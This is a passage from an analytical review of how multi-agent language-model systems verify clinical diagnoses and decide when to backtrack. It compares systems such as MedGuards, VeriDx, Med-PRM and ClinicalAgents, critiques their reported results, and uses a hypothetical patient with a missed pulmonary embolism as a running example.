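Voting without discussion takes less compute than discussion, but it doesn't always help. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on diagnoses from real hospital records. The model scored 75.8 alone, 74.0 when several agents with the same prompt voted, and 76.4 when it sampled ten lines of reasoning and took the most common answer.

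The best evidence for panels with newer models comes from *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, on 190 difficult published hospital cases. Each model chose one to five specialist roles for each case, wrote an opinion in each role, and combined the opinions into a report. The roles then voted on the report and criticised it for up to five rounds, and a moderator revised it. On average, the final report scored higher than the leading specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both.

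The largest gains were in ranking the patient's problems, keeping to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently. Safety and the quality of the final conclusion, which includes agreement with the true diagnosis, improved less. Exam accuracy may therefore understate how much a panel improves a second opinion, since multiple-choice scores don't measure the quality of the plan or how clearly the risks are explained.

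The comparison does not show that the criticism caused the gains. The final report drew on every specialist's opinion and used more computation, so combining the opinions without discussion might have done as well. The scores also come from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was one of the eight systems compared. Bokov and colleagues tuned its instructions to physicians' ratings of 110 other cases, but physicians did not score the 190 cases in this comparison.

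### Finding planted errors in clinical notes

Review may work better when the reviewer has one narrow task. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the correction of clinical notes into three tasks. First, two agents separately judge whether a note contains an error. If they disagree, a third agent reads their reasoning and stated confidence and decides. The system finds the faulty sentence in the same way, and then a single agent rewrites it. The main test used MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error, for instance in the diagnosis or the drug treatment.

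| Model | Error detected or ruled out correctly, alone | With MedGuards | Faulty sentence located, alone | With MedGuards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 68% | 41% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 71% | 42% | 61% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 70% | 77% | 32% | 72% |

These gains are much larger than any from self-review. Two doctors also rated a small sample of the corrections, 20 for each version of two models, and preferred those made with MedGuards.

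Disagreement between agents helped less than one would expect from the system's design. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a single agent doing every task judged 59% of notes correctly. Assigning the rewriting to a second agent raised this to 69%, and using all seven agents raised it to 71%. The extra agents helped more with locating the faulty sentence, where the same three versions scored 42%, 48% and 61%.

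When the first two agents disagreed about whether a note contained an error, the third agent did no better than chance at picking the right answer. One of the two had to be right, so guessing would succeed half the time. The third agent chose correctly in 50 of 107 disputes with Doubao and 97 of 200 with GPT-4o-mini. (The GPT-4o-mini counts imply an overall accuracy of 65%, not the 70% in the main results, so they may come from another run.) When the first two agents agreed, they were right 80% of the time with Doubao and 69% with GPT-4o-mini. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a human should read the note, but the system has another agent settle it instead.

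The MedGuards agents also wrote far more text, about 2,450 tokens per note compared with an average of 48 for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. A single model allowed to write that much reasoning might have closed part of the performance gap, but Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison with matched compute.

False alarms would matter more outside the test. Doubao's version flagged half of the 925 test notes. If a verifier correctly classified 77% of faulty notes and 77% of correct ones, and 5% of a hospital's notes had errors, then among 1,000 notes it would flag 39 of the 50 with errors and about 219 of the 950 without. Only about one flag in seven would be right, so automatic rewriting could easily do more harm than good.

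As in the DxDirector test, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than a mistake that fits the rest of the record, such as Mrs Brandt's "pneumonia".

### The cough that came before the drug

One informal test suggests that what a reviewing agent checks can matter more than how many agents there are. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes a case that Peter Farag, an internal medicine specialist, gave to a series of models. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. She forgets to mention the cough at a later routine check-up and leaves with a prescription for enalapril, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. The model has to find what triggered the cough, and may ask questions until it is confident.

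In a case Farag used to test language models, a patient's cough began before she took enalapril, so the drug cannot be the trigger. All eight models he tested in September 2025 named enalapril as the trigger without first asking a question. In March 2026 he tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, Grok 4.20 was sometimes right, and the other 11 were never right.

Grok 4.20 answers by running several instances of itself that debate. Farag ran it 40 times and read the debates. By his account, it succeeded when one instance took on checking the order of events, or when the leading instance stepped in to do so. Otherwise the instances tended to agree on enalapril. Gemini apparently checked the order of events at the start, without a long debate.

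Polevikov also links success to the length of the debate, reporting success rates of 0% for debates under 25 seconds, 2.5% for those under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. The last two figures cannot both be success rates within 40 runs, because a rate of 2.5% needs at least 40 runs in the shorter group, which leaves none for the longer one. They may instead be shares of some total, such as 1 and 39 out of 40. Even if longer debates did succeed more often, the extra time may not be the cause. Checking the timeline may have taken longer, in which case giving the agents more time would not necessarily make them check it.

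The test is a single case designed to mislead, and its expected answer is debatable. In the answer key, the trigger is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn. The case rules out enalapril but does not establish reflux, and the patient's asthma could also explain her cough. Models that blamed enalapril were clearly wrong, but a model that named asthma or asked for more information would have reasoned well.

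The test is still useful as an example of a specific check. "Did the cause come before the effect?" has a definite answer in the record, whereas "Is this reasoning sound?" can lead a model to approve whatever looks familiar. An agent told to list everything that happened to Mrs Brandt in the month before she became breathless would have a reason to ask about operations, unlike one told to review the pneumonia diagnosis carefully.

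## Checking a step against evidence, guidelines and disease profiles

When a model reviews the diagnosis of pneumonia using only Mrs Brandt's record and its own judgement, it has little to check the diagnosis against, because nothing in the record contradicts it. If the model also has a list of what the diagnosis requires, and the list includes ruling out a clot, it can see that the scan is missing even if it has judged pneumonia likely. A guideline is also independent of her case, so it cannot contain the model's early mistake about her.

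The most dependable standard is one that a program can apply by itself. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes such checks for risk-of-bias assessment, the task of judging how far a medical study's design may have distorted its results. Guidelines for this task set out criteria and decision paths, so a program can check each step of a model's reasoning against fixed rules. Training with these checks gave an F1 up to 6.5% higher than training that rewarded only a correct final label. Few diagnostic steps follow such fixed rules. A program can check a drug dose against a patient's weight, but it can't easily tell whether a doctor has considered a clot seriously enough. In most medical verifiers, a language model therefore still makes the judgement, and the outside material narrows what it has to judge.

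### Mrs Brandt's pneumonia against its profile

VeriDx, the verifier that Cao and Chen built, has a profile for nearly every lung disease. A language model extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each one lists the disease's typical picture, findings for and against it, diseases that resemble it, facts that are often missing, key tests, and the conditions for closing the case.

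Suppose the model's first output for Mrs Brandt lists only pneumonia, presents that diagnosis as settled, and proposes a blood test for inflammation and a sputum culture. VeriDx first searches for a profile with the same name, then for a known alias, then for an approximate match. "Pneumonia" matches a profile name directly. A language model then compares Mrs Brandt's record and the test plan with that profile. The profile in this table is invented and much simplified.

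| Part of the profile | Requirement | Mrs Brandt's case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required findings | Cough or breathlessness, a raised temperature, a new shadow on the lung | All present | Satisfied |
| Contrary findings | No sign of another cause, such as a swollen leg | Nobody has looked at her legs | Unresolved |
| Rival diseases | Consider pulmonary embolism and heart failure | The model considered neither | Violated |
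| Key tests | Order a test that separates pneumonia from its dangerous rivals | Both planned tests look for infection | Violated |
| Closing conditions | Exclude dangerous rivals before settling | The model has already settled | Violated |

Cao and Chen's label "unresolved" prevents a finding that nobody has looked for from counting as a negative finding. A plain yes-or-no checklist could treat an unrecorded swelling as absent and pass the diagnosis. They don't define the exact boundary between "unresolved" and "violated", but in the table, a requirement is violated if the model skipped something it had to do before reaching its conclusion.

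The verifier may then make only local changes. It may delete a disease if the record contains explicit evidence against it, add a missing alternative diagnosis, add tests, or postpone the final diagnosis. Pneumonia therefore stays on Mrs Brandt's list, and the sputum culture stays in her plan. The verifier adds embolism to the list, and a leg examination and a CT scan of the lung arteries to the plan. When the new results arrive, the verifier runs again and checks whether embolism meets the requirements of its own profile.

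Restricting the changes also limits the damage from false alarms. A mistaken flag usually adds an entry or a test and leaves a correct diagnosis in place. This keeps d low in the net-gain formula, where d is the share of wrongly flagged answers that the system makes incorrect.

### What the profiles contribute

Cao and Chen tested the verifier on their 188 lung cases. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which also received the medical images. A language model graded each part of the work from 0 to 1.

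| Version | Revising the diagnosis | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Verifier without profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Verifier without the closing check | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Full verifier | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Full verifier, profiles by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Without disease profiles, the verifier barely improved diagnosis and made treatment plans worse than using no verifier. This fits the weak results of models that review their own answers. The version without profiles presumably used much of the same computation as the full verifier, which makes it less likely that the full verifier's gains came mainly from extra computation.

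Profiles written by specialist physicians were only slightly better than the extracted ones. The 0.01 difference in final diagnosis scores could easily be due to chance, because scores varied by about 0.14 from case to case. Better profiles would therefore probably not improve VeriDx much on these cases.

The two kinds of change mostly improved different scores. When the verifier could change only the list of diseases, the score for revising the diagnosis rose to 0.66, but the score for choosing tests reached only 0.34. When it could change only the tests, the scores were 0.42 and 0.64. Either change alone raised the final diagnosis score to between 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.71 for both together. The pattern was much the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose final diagnosis score rose from 0.59 to 0.71, and for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

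The largest gains are in the score for choosing tests. They are also the least surprising, because that score rewards coverage of the tests that specialists considered necessary, and the verifier adds tests listed as necessary in guidelines. The final diagnosis is a better measure, because the verifier runs only after the first two stages and doesn't edit the final answer. Part of the gain in diagnosis probably comes from better evidence, since each added test can provide a result that the model would not otherwise have received.

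The score that rose from 0.60 to 0.71 combines correctness with how specific and complete the answer is and whether it includes invented diseases, so the rise does not mean that 11 more patients in every 100 got the right diagnosis. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of only 0.31 with the same images but no verifier, and Cao and Chen give no accuracy figure for the version with the verifier.

Language models also do nearly all of the evaluation. They extract the claims, decide whether each requirement is met, and grade the result. Cao and Chen acknowledge that a misread finding can spread through the verifier, as it can through a diagnosis. If the grader misreads the same finding, the score will not reflect the error. The paper reports no comparison between the grader's scores and clinicians' for these cases. The profiles and cases cover only lung disease.

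### Checks without a profile library

Disease profiles require guidelines and a lot of physicians' time. *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early alternative called Dual-Inf. One model proposes diagnoses from the symptoms, a second recalls the typical symptoms of each proposed disease, and a third compares both results with the patient's notes. A diagnosis with too few supporting points goes back to the first model for another attempt.

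Working backward from pneumonia would give cough, fever and a shadow on the lung, and Mrs Brandt has all three. If the threshold is three supporting points, pneumonia passes. The count measures how well pneumonia fits but not whether a clot fits equally well, and a clot is compared with pneumonia only if the first model proposed it. The symptom lists also come from a model's memory, so the check is only partly independent of the model.

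You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, check a diagnosis by changing the evidence. Medical teachers do something similar when they ask students how a diagnosis would change without a particular symptom. Here, agents in specialist roles edit the case by removing, reversing, replacing, weakening or strengthening a finding, or occasionally by adding a new one. They then measure how the model's confidence changes:

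CPG = |P(original) − P(edited)|

CPG stands for counterfactual probability gap. P(original) and P(edited) are the probabilities that the model assigns to its diagnoses of the original and edited cases. If the model is 80% sure that Mrs Brandt has pneumonia when her X-ray shows the shadow and 35% sure when it doesn't, the gap is 0.45, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the shadow.

The formula measures only the change in confidence, so it can miss a change in the diagnosis itself. If an edit turns 80% confidence in pneumonia into 80% confidence in embolism, the gap is zero. The system partly compensates by also considering how different the two diagnoses are when it selects which edits to show the specialists.

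You et al. tested the method with seven models on three sets of 80 to 100 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gained the most. It averaged 39.0%, 13.2 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Stronger models usually gained less. On one set of emergency cases, a small medical model scored lower with the method (22.5%) than when it was just shown a few solved examples (26.7%).

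The whole system includes specialist reports and several rounds of discussion, so its results cannot be attributed to the edits alone. Removing the edits lowered Llama's accuracy on 30 cases from 43.3% (13 correct diagnoses) to 23.3% (seven). This was the largest drop from removing any component, but it is a rough estimate because there were so few cases. Two physicians each compared 12 pairs of explanations, and they preferred the new method's in 16 of 24 judgements and the ordinary prompt's in four. They still found factual errors in nine of their 24 ratings of the new method.

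The gap shows which findings the model relies on, which may not be the right ones. In 79% to 90% of edits that left the diagnosis unchanged, the model's confidence fell, so the agents evidently picked findings the model relied on. But a model that wrongly treated a shadow on the lung as ruling out a clot would also produce a large gap for the shadow. You et al. acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct reasoning without outside knowledge.

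Adding a finding might be the most useful edit for Mrs Brandt. If adding "knee replacement sixteen days ago" changes the diagnosis from pneumonia to embolism, someone should ask whether she has had an operation. The method adds findings sparingly and doesn't turn them into questions for the patient, although it could be used that way.

### Evidence graphs

A third design checks reasoning against the patient's findings. In *MedMMV* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes several separate lines of reasoning about the same case. Other agents extract findings from the notes and images, add knowledge from a web search, and connect everything in an evidence graph. A detector compares each step with the graph and sends unsupported steps back for revision, up to three times. The system then chooses the line of reasoning with the best combined score for how well the evidence supports it, how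 logically coherent it is and how little revision it needed.

With GPT-5, this raised accuracy from 67.9% to 73.6% on hard exam questions with images and from 32.4% to 39.5% on hard text questions. When the system instead chose at random among the repaired lines of reasoning, accuracy was 68.6% and 33.3%, less than a point above GPT-5 alone, so repair by itself seems to have added little. But removing the detector lowered accuracy by about four points, perhaps because the amount of repair a line of reasoning needs is a good sign of its quality. If so, the check against the evidence is more useful for choosing between answers than for correcting them.

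Outside knowledge mattered even less, since removing the web search lowered the score by only about half a point. The researchers also corrupted up to 40% of the graph, and accuracy stayed above 72%. They present this as robustness, but it may mean the answers don't depend much on the graph.

Accuracy may not measure the whole benefit. Twenty-seven physicians rated the truthfulness of the system's explanations at 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for those from GPT-5 alone, but found the system's slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues warn that mistakes in the graph spread to the reasoning and that the system has no robust way of correcting them. For example, if the graph contains "calves normal", it will support a step that dismisses a clot in Mrs Brandt's lung.

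### Models trained to score single steps

All these checks need several calls to a large model. A process reward model needs less compute, since it is usually a small model trained to estimate the probability that each step of an argument is correct. Its training labels are hard to get. A common method has a model continue the argument many times from a given step, and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. On hard questions, this marks many sound early steps as wrong, because the model fails later for other reasons.

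*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) labels the steps with a large model that is given clinical guidelines and medical literature relevant to the question. On 180 steps from six questions, the correlation between these labels and experts' judgements was 0.74 for easy questions and 0.71 for hard ones. For labels from the common method, it was 0.64 to 0.70 for easy questions and 0.31 to 0.34 for hard ones. However, the labelling model was also given the correct answers, which the finished scorer does not have.

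In one example from the Med-PRM paper, a model had to explain why a pregnant woman had too much amniotic fluid. It reasoned soundly for four steps, then claimed that a blockage in the baby's urinary tract could be the cause. Med-PRM had retrieved literature showing that such a blockage leads to too little fluid, and its scores dropped sharply from that step on. A scorer trained with the common method gave the false step a fairly high score.

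Med-PRM generates 64 lines of reasoning for each question and scores each line by its weakest step. It then adds up the scores of the lines that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On US medical licensing questions, three small models scored 3.4 to 4.3 points higher with Med-PRM than with a majority vote among the same 64 lines.

A diagnostic pipeline needs to find the faulty step in an argument, which is harder than choosing an answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 6,500 medical questions. Language models inserted 14 kinds of error into correct arguments, and 86 physicians helped check the labels. In one example, the argument includes an invented tumour marker result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, so checking only the final answer would miss the error. The table shows how four reviewers handled arguments that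 contained errors.

| Reviewer | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Small model trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Med-PRM found the most errors of the four, but it also flagged three in five correct steps, so a pipeline that stopped at every flag would make little progress. Even GPT-5.4 flagged about a quarter of the correct steps. The small trained model did much better and raised a false alarm in only 2% of the arguments without errors. But its training examples came from the same process as the test, so it may do worse on the mistakes that models make naturally. The labels are also partly a matter of opinion. Independent physicians agreed on 85% of a sample of 5,763 steps.

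Zheng and colleagues' trained model raised fewer false alarms than Med-PRM but helped less with choosing answers. When it weighted the votes of the same three small models on the same licensing questions, again with 64 attempts each, it improved on a majority vote by 0.2 to 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 to 4.3 for Med-PRM. A scorer that raises more false alarms can still rank good arguments above bad ones, because a vote depends only on their relative scores. Med-PRM also reads retrieved documents when it scores an answer. A good result on answer selection is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can decide when a pipeline should stop.

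The trained model's detection rate varied widely by type of error. It flagged 97.5% of steps with an altered number, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks, 67.2% of steps with a wrong medical fact and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. Adding more training examples with missed safety checks helped considerably but slightly increased false alarms. For Mrs Brandt, the missing prerequisite is the question about recent operations. A scorer that reads only the argument has little to flag, because nothing in it is false, whereas a disease profile lists what the argument should include.

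### What false alarms cost

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on 1,000 real radiology reports with no planted errors, so errors were rare. The model looked for contradictions and omissions within each report, such as a left-sided finding that appears on the right in the conclusion. Physicians reviewed every flagged report.

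The researchers compared three versions. The first used a single prompt to have OpenAI's o3 find errors and dismiss false alarms. The second added a cheap model that first removed headers and other text outside the findings and conclusion. The third also split o3's work into two passes, one to list possible errors and one to re-examine them.

| Version | Real errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
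|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Cleaned report, one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Cleaned report, separate second pass | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The separate pass halved the number of false alarms without missing any error that the other versions had found. The small rise in real errors found could be chance, or a model may search more thoroughly when it doesn't have to rule out false errors at the same time.

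Many of the false alarms that the third version removed came from reading sentences too literally. One report described no masses in the low pelvis and, elsewhere, cancer in the pelvic bones. The first two versions flagged a contradiction, but the third correctly treated one sentence as being about the pelvic cavity and the other as being about the bones. In a sample of 30 remaining false alarms, 16 flagged acceptable wording and 13 flagged a discrepancy without good reason.

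Reviewing the flags cost far more than running the models. Kim and colleagues estimate a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. At one minute per flag, review would cost about $900 per 1,000 reports with the first version and about $420 with the third. The cost of running the models fell from $9.72 to $5.57. The saving in radiologists' time may be smaller in practice, because the remaining flags are harder to judge than the ones the system removed.

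The method's performance also depends on the model. With the smaller o4-mini in place of o3, the third version found 12 errors, and only 8.1% of its flags were correct. On two other collections of 300 chest X-ray reports each, the third version again had the fewest false alarms, but each collection yielded only two real errors. Nobody reviewed the reports without flags, so the number of errors that all three versions missed is unknown.

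Even the best version raised about five false alarms for every real error. A radiologist can dismiss one in about a minute, but a false alarm in a diagnostic pipeline may lead to another test. If a verifier adds embolism to the possible diagnoses for every breathless patient with a cough, many people will be exposed to the radiation and contrast dye of a CT scan for no benefit. Cao and Chen define a rate of excessive testing for VeriDx, but they don't report how the verifier changed it. A second pass before each added scan might help there too, as long as it doesn't also remove the scan Mrs Brandt needs.

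### Errors that pass every check

Suppose a template has entered "calves normal" and "no recent operations" in Mrs Brandt's record. VeriDx would still list embolism as a rival diagnosis, but the verifier could reasonably rate a clot as unlikely and accept pneumonia. Editing the case would show how much the model relies on the two entries, but not that they are false. An evidence graph would include both as findings, and a step scorer would rate "no risk factors for a clot" as consistent with the record. Guidelines and literature can't help, because they describe diseases, not Mrs Brandt. Combining all four checks would not help either, because they all depend on the same record.

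VeriDx could even make such an error harder to correct. If the verifier treats the false entries as explicit evidence against embolism and deletes that diagnosis, later prompts include a note that strong evidence has excluded it and that the model should not add it again. When a nurse finds the swelling an hour later, that note could keep the model from adding embolism back.

If neither the model nor any of the matched profiles mentions a disease, nothing prompts the verifier to check for it. A library of lung diseases might well leave out diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that makes patients breathe fast and deeply. All 188 of Cao and Chen's test cases are lung cases, so their results can't show how often a breathless patient's real illness would lie outside the library. If the model does propose a disease without a profile, VeriDx may have a model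 generate one and add it to the library, apparently before any physician has reviewed it. The proposed diagnosis is then checked against a standard that also came from a model.

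## How backtracking decides when to return and where

A check that finds a gap in Mrs Brandt's case helps her only if the system acts on it. Backtracking involves four decisions: whether to go back, which stage to return to, which later conclusions to discard, and when to stop. Suppose a check finds that nobody has asked her about recent operations. The system should return to the interview, the only stage that can supply the answer. Once she mentions her knee replacement, it should discard "low risk of a clot" and the decision not to scan, but keep her pulse and temperature. It should stop once the scan shows the clot, without going on to test for asthma.

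Unlike a plain chain of reasoning, which makes none of these decisions, ClinicalAgents makes all four. Ge and colleagues give formulas for most of them.

### Choosing the next action

ClinicalAgents adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning by language models, divides the method into four phases. The program selects a promising position, expands it with possible next moves, simulates how the game might continue, and passes the results back so that it explores good moves more often.

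In ClinicalAgents, a move is an action such as calling the imaging agent, searching the guidelines, going back or finishing. The orchestrator gives every action a preference score, and the system keeps the K actions with the highest scores. It then runs N simulated continuations from each and gives every simulated step a reward:

R = α × max(0, G) + (1 − α) × max(0, C) − γ × [G ≤ 0 and C ≤ 0]

G is the drop in the number of critical items of evidence still missing, and C is the rise in the model's confidence in its leading diagnosis. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The square bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false, so a step that neither closes a gap nor raises confidence loses γ. (One version of the paper prints the change in missing evidence with the opposite sign, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

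The value of an action, Q(a), is the average total reward of its N continuations, with later rewards counting slightly less. The system picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ × O(a)

where O(a) is the orchestrator's preference score and λ is its weight.

Suppose that after Mrs Brandt's X-ray the model is 70% confident in pneumonia and lists two missing items, a sputum culture and any recent operations. The paper gives no values for the weights, so this example assumes α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, with each reward counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. One simulated continuation starts with a question about operations.

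| Simulated step | Missing items | Confidence in leading diagnosis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about operations: new knee sixteen days ago | 2 → 3 | 70% → 50% | −0.20 |
| Examine the legs: left calf swollen | 3 → 2 | 50% → 60% | 0.55 |
| CT scan of the lung arteries: clot | 2 → 1 | 60% → 95% | 0.68 |

The total reward for the question about operations is 0.84 after discounting. A sputum culture that grows bacteria would close one gap and raise confidence in pneumonia to 80%, for a reward of 0.55. The question therefore scores higher than the culture if the simulation looks three steps ahead. If it looks only one step ahead, the question scores much lower, because the answer opens two new gaps and lowers the model's confidence, and the reward penalises this even though the answer should change the model's diagnosis.

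The 0.84 also holds only if the simulated Mrs Brandt always reports an operation. If she denies one in half the continuations, and each of those gets 0.53, the average drops to 0.68. With preference scores of 0.3 for the question and 0.6 for the culture, and λ = 0.5, the culture then scores higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.83 for the question.

The usual selection rule gives less weight to such preferences over time. In the version that *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses, the bonus for a preferred action shrinks each time the search tries that action, so the search eventually tries neglected actions too. ClinicalAgents simulates every candidate equally often and its bonus never shrinks, so running more simulations does not reduce a model's bias toward, for example, pneumonia tests.

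It is also unclear where the simulated results come from. Ge and colleagues describe each step as executing the chosen agent or tool and updating the memory. If the simulations read results from the case file, the system has a test's result before deciding whether to order the test, which no doctor does. If the model generates the results itself, they will probably fit its leading diagnosis, such as pneumonia.

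*MIRA* (2026) uses a tree search to produce training examples for an image-reading agent. It runs 20 simulations per case and adds three branches at each expansion, which takes 60 calls to a large model for the expansions alone. ClinicalAgents uses an average of 23,438 tokens per case, which would leave fewer than 400 for each of 60 calls. Either its search runs far fewer simulations, or the token count leaves some of them out.

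### One return, from trigger to scan

After each new set of hypotheses, the model lists the critical evidence that is still missing. The trigger for going back is

Φ = 1 if the list contains at least one item, and 0 if it is empty

The system returns to the stage that can provide the missing evidence, such as the imaging stage for a scan or the interview for a symptom. The orchestrator updates the working memory and then picks the stage using its own preference scores. The formula for that choice doesn't include the simulated rewards.

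Suppose the search has chosen the sputum culture. The model is now 80% confident in pneumonia, but "recent operations" is still on its list of missing evidence, so the system returns to the interview. Mrs Brandt mentions her knee. The model adds embolism to its hypotheses, and a leg examination and a CT scan to the list. The system goes back for these, a nurse finds the swollen calf, and the scan shows the clot. With nothing left on the list, the system can move on to treatment. The trigger made up for the search's poor choice only because "recent operations" was on the list.

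Ge and colleagues limit a run to four steps. A step is presumably a full round of forming and checking hypotheses, since one of their worked cases contains three such rounds. Mrs Brandt's case also takes three, but it would take all four if the leg examination had to come before the scan.

The formulas are less specific about what to discard. Hypotheses can be removed from the record and findings only accumulate, but earlier stages also produce conclusions that depend on both hypotheses and findings. ClinicalAgents puts the current hypotheses into the imaging agent's prompt so that the agent looks for matching findings. If the agent read Mrs Brandt's X-ray when pneumonia was the only hypothesis, it should read the image again once embolism is on the list, but the published rules for a return don't require this.

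Models can fail at this even when a person tells them to start again. In one example from *JFTA-Bench* (2026), which tests the diagnosis of machine faults, the user withdraws an earlier judgement about a pump and warns that later judgements may be wrong too. The model accepts the correction but still treats two causes as ruled out and moves to the next item on its old path. A medical system that made the same mistake would record Mrs Brandt's operation but keep its conclusion that no scan was needed.

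Choosing which step to return to is also harder when the error is something other than missing evidence. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses one model to judge a partial run and another to choose the step to return to. The second model first checks the judgement, because the first sometimes labels an unfinished run as failed. ClinicalAgents has no comparable check of its list of missing evidence before it backtracks.

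### Errors the trigger misses

The model that proposes the diagnosis also lists the missing evidence that would make the system backtrack. The published prompt asks for a disease, the evidence for it, a confidence score and the missing evidence in a single answer. A model that has proposed only pneumonia may well list a sputum culture and a blood count as missing. The system would then go back for both, log two successful searches for evidence, and treat Mrs Brandt with antibiotics. Past cases can suggest other missing evidence, but the system also uses its current hypotheses to search for those cases.

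The reward has a similar weakness because it depends on the model's own confidence. Even an inflammation test that barely helps distinguish pneumonia from a clot would receive a reward.

The trigger does not detect a misreading of complete evidence. If Mrs Brandt has had her scan and the imaging agent overlooks the clot, no item is missing and Φ is 0. *CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 wrong diagnoses by an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had to gather evidence from real hospital records. In 37.6% of them the agent had enough evidence but did not use it properly. The decisive evidence was incomplete in 50.4%, and the evidence conflicted in 12.0%. A perfect detector of missing evidence would therefore have missed about half of these errors.

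The two worked cases from ClinicalAgents don't fit the formula neatly either. In the successful one, a patient has a cough, purulent sputum, a low fever and weight loss, and the system suspects bacterial pneumonia. Blood tests support an infection, but the X-ray shows a mass with spiky edges and a cavity at the top of the lung. The system goes back, adds lung cancer and tuberculosis, and confirms all three diseases. It went back because of a surprising finding rather than a missing one. The model may have responded to the surprise by listing tests it now needed, in which case the trigger works only if the model recognises the surprise.

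In the unsuccessful case, a patient with advanced cervical cancer, the system backtracked twice, partly for tests that were not in the case file, and two of the correct diagnoses stayed unresolved. The backtracking trigger does not distinguish between evidence that a test could supply and evidence that nobody can supply.

### What the 83% and 64% mean

Ge and colleagues report that when its first hypothesis was wrong, ClinicalAgents backtracked in 83% of cases and reached the correct diagnosis in 64%. The paper doesn't report how often the system recovered without backtracking, so the success rate of backtracking could be anywhere from 57% to 77%. It is 77% (64/83) if every recovery followed backtracking, and 57% (47/83) if the system also recovered in all of the 17% of cases where it didn't backtrack.

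More importantly, both percentages cover only cases that started wrong. The paper does not report how often the model went back when its first hypothesis was right. A model asked what is missing can nearly always name something, so it might go back in 83% of those cases too, and the trigger would then not help distinguish wrong diagnoses from right ones. The paper also does not report how many correct diagnoses were changed to wrong ones after a return, or how many cases started wrong.

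A chain without backtracking probably recovers from many of the same mistakes, because it also receives test results after its first guess. ClinicalAgents scored only 0.02 higher than such a chain on the 0.2 to 1 scale for diagnoses. Backtracking therefore seems unlikely to have corrected most of the 64%, unless few first hypotheses were wrong or backtracking also replaced many correct ones with wrong ones.

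"Correct" probably includes partial matches. The final diagnoses averaged 0.60 on that scale, so at most half of them can have been full matches. If 64% of the cases that began with a wrong diagnosis had ended with a full match, more than half of those that began with a right one would have had to end without a full match.

In the same table, the system excluded at least one hypothesis in 94% of cases. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because excluding one hypothesis is easy when a case begins with many, and the cervical cancer case began with eight.

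### Going back when a result is surprising

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a system that returns to planning when a test result conflicts with the model's prediction. At each branching point, DxChain proposes two or three strategies. One rules out emergencies, one pursues the most likely diagnosis, and one considers a less obvious cause. The model must predict the test results for each strategy, and another call to the model then compares the actual results with that prediction.

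The paper describes this comparison as a score with a threshold, but the published prompt contains only a yes-or-no question about whether the finding matched. A final review can also return the case to planning, and a run may last up to 20 turns.

This design would handle the X-ray with the unexpected mass better than a list of missing evidence would. But the model has to predict a result that the rival diseases would not also produce. If it predicts that pneumonia will raise Mrs Brandt's inflammation markers, and they are raised, it has no reason to backtrack. The strategy that rules out emergencies is more likely to help her, because it could lead to a scan before any result looks odd.

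DxChain also limits how far it can backtrack. Before planning, a model writes a profile of the patient's acute symptoms, chronic conditions and risk factors, which Lv and colleagues describe as an immutable anchor. If the profile wrongly lists Mrs Brandt as having no risk factors for a clot, that error remains however often the system revises its plan.

On 1,000 heart cases with GPT-4.1-mini, adding the planner raised the accuracy of the main diagnosis from 75.4% to 86.7%, and accuracy was 86.3% after a later debate. The planning stage also added specialist agents and searches for information, so the gain can't be credited to replanning alone. The same step raised the average number of diagnoses per patient from 11.0 to 17.1, compared with about 14 in the records. Lv and colleagues don't report how often the system replanned, or how often replanning corrected a diagnosis or made one worse.

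### Separate remedies for missing and ignored evidence

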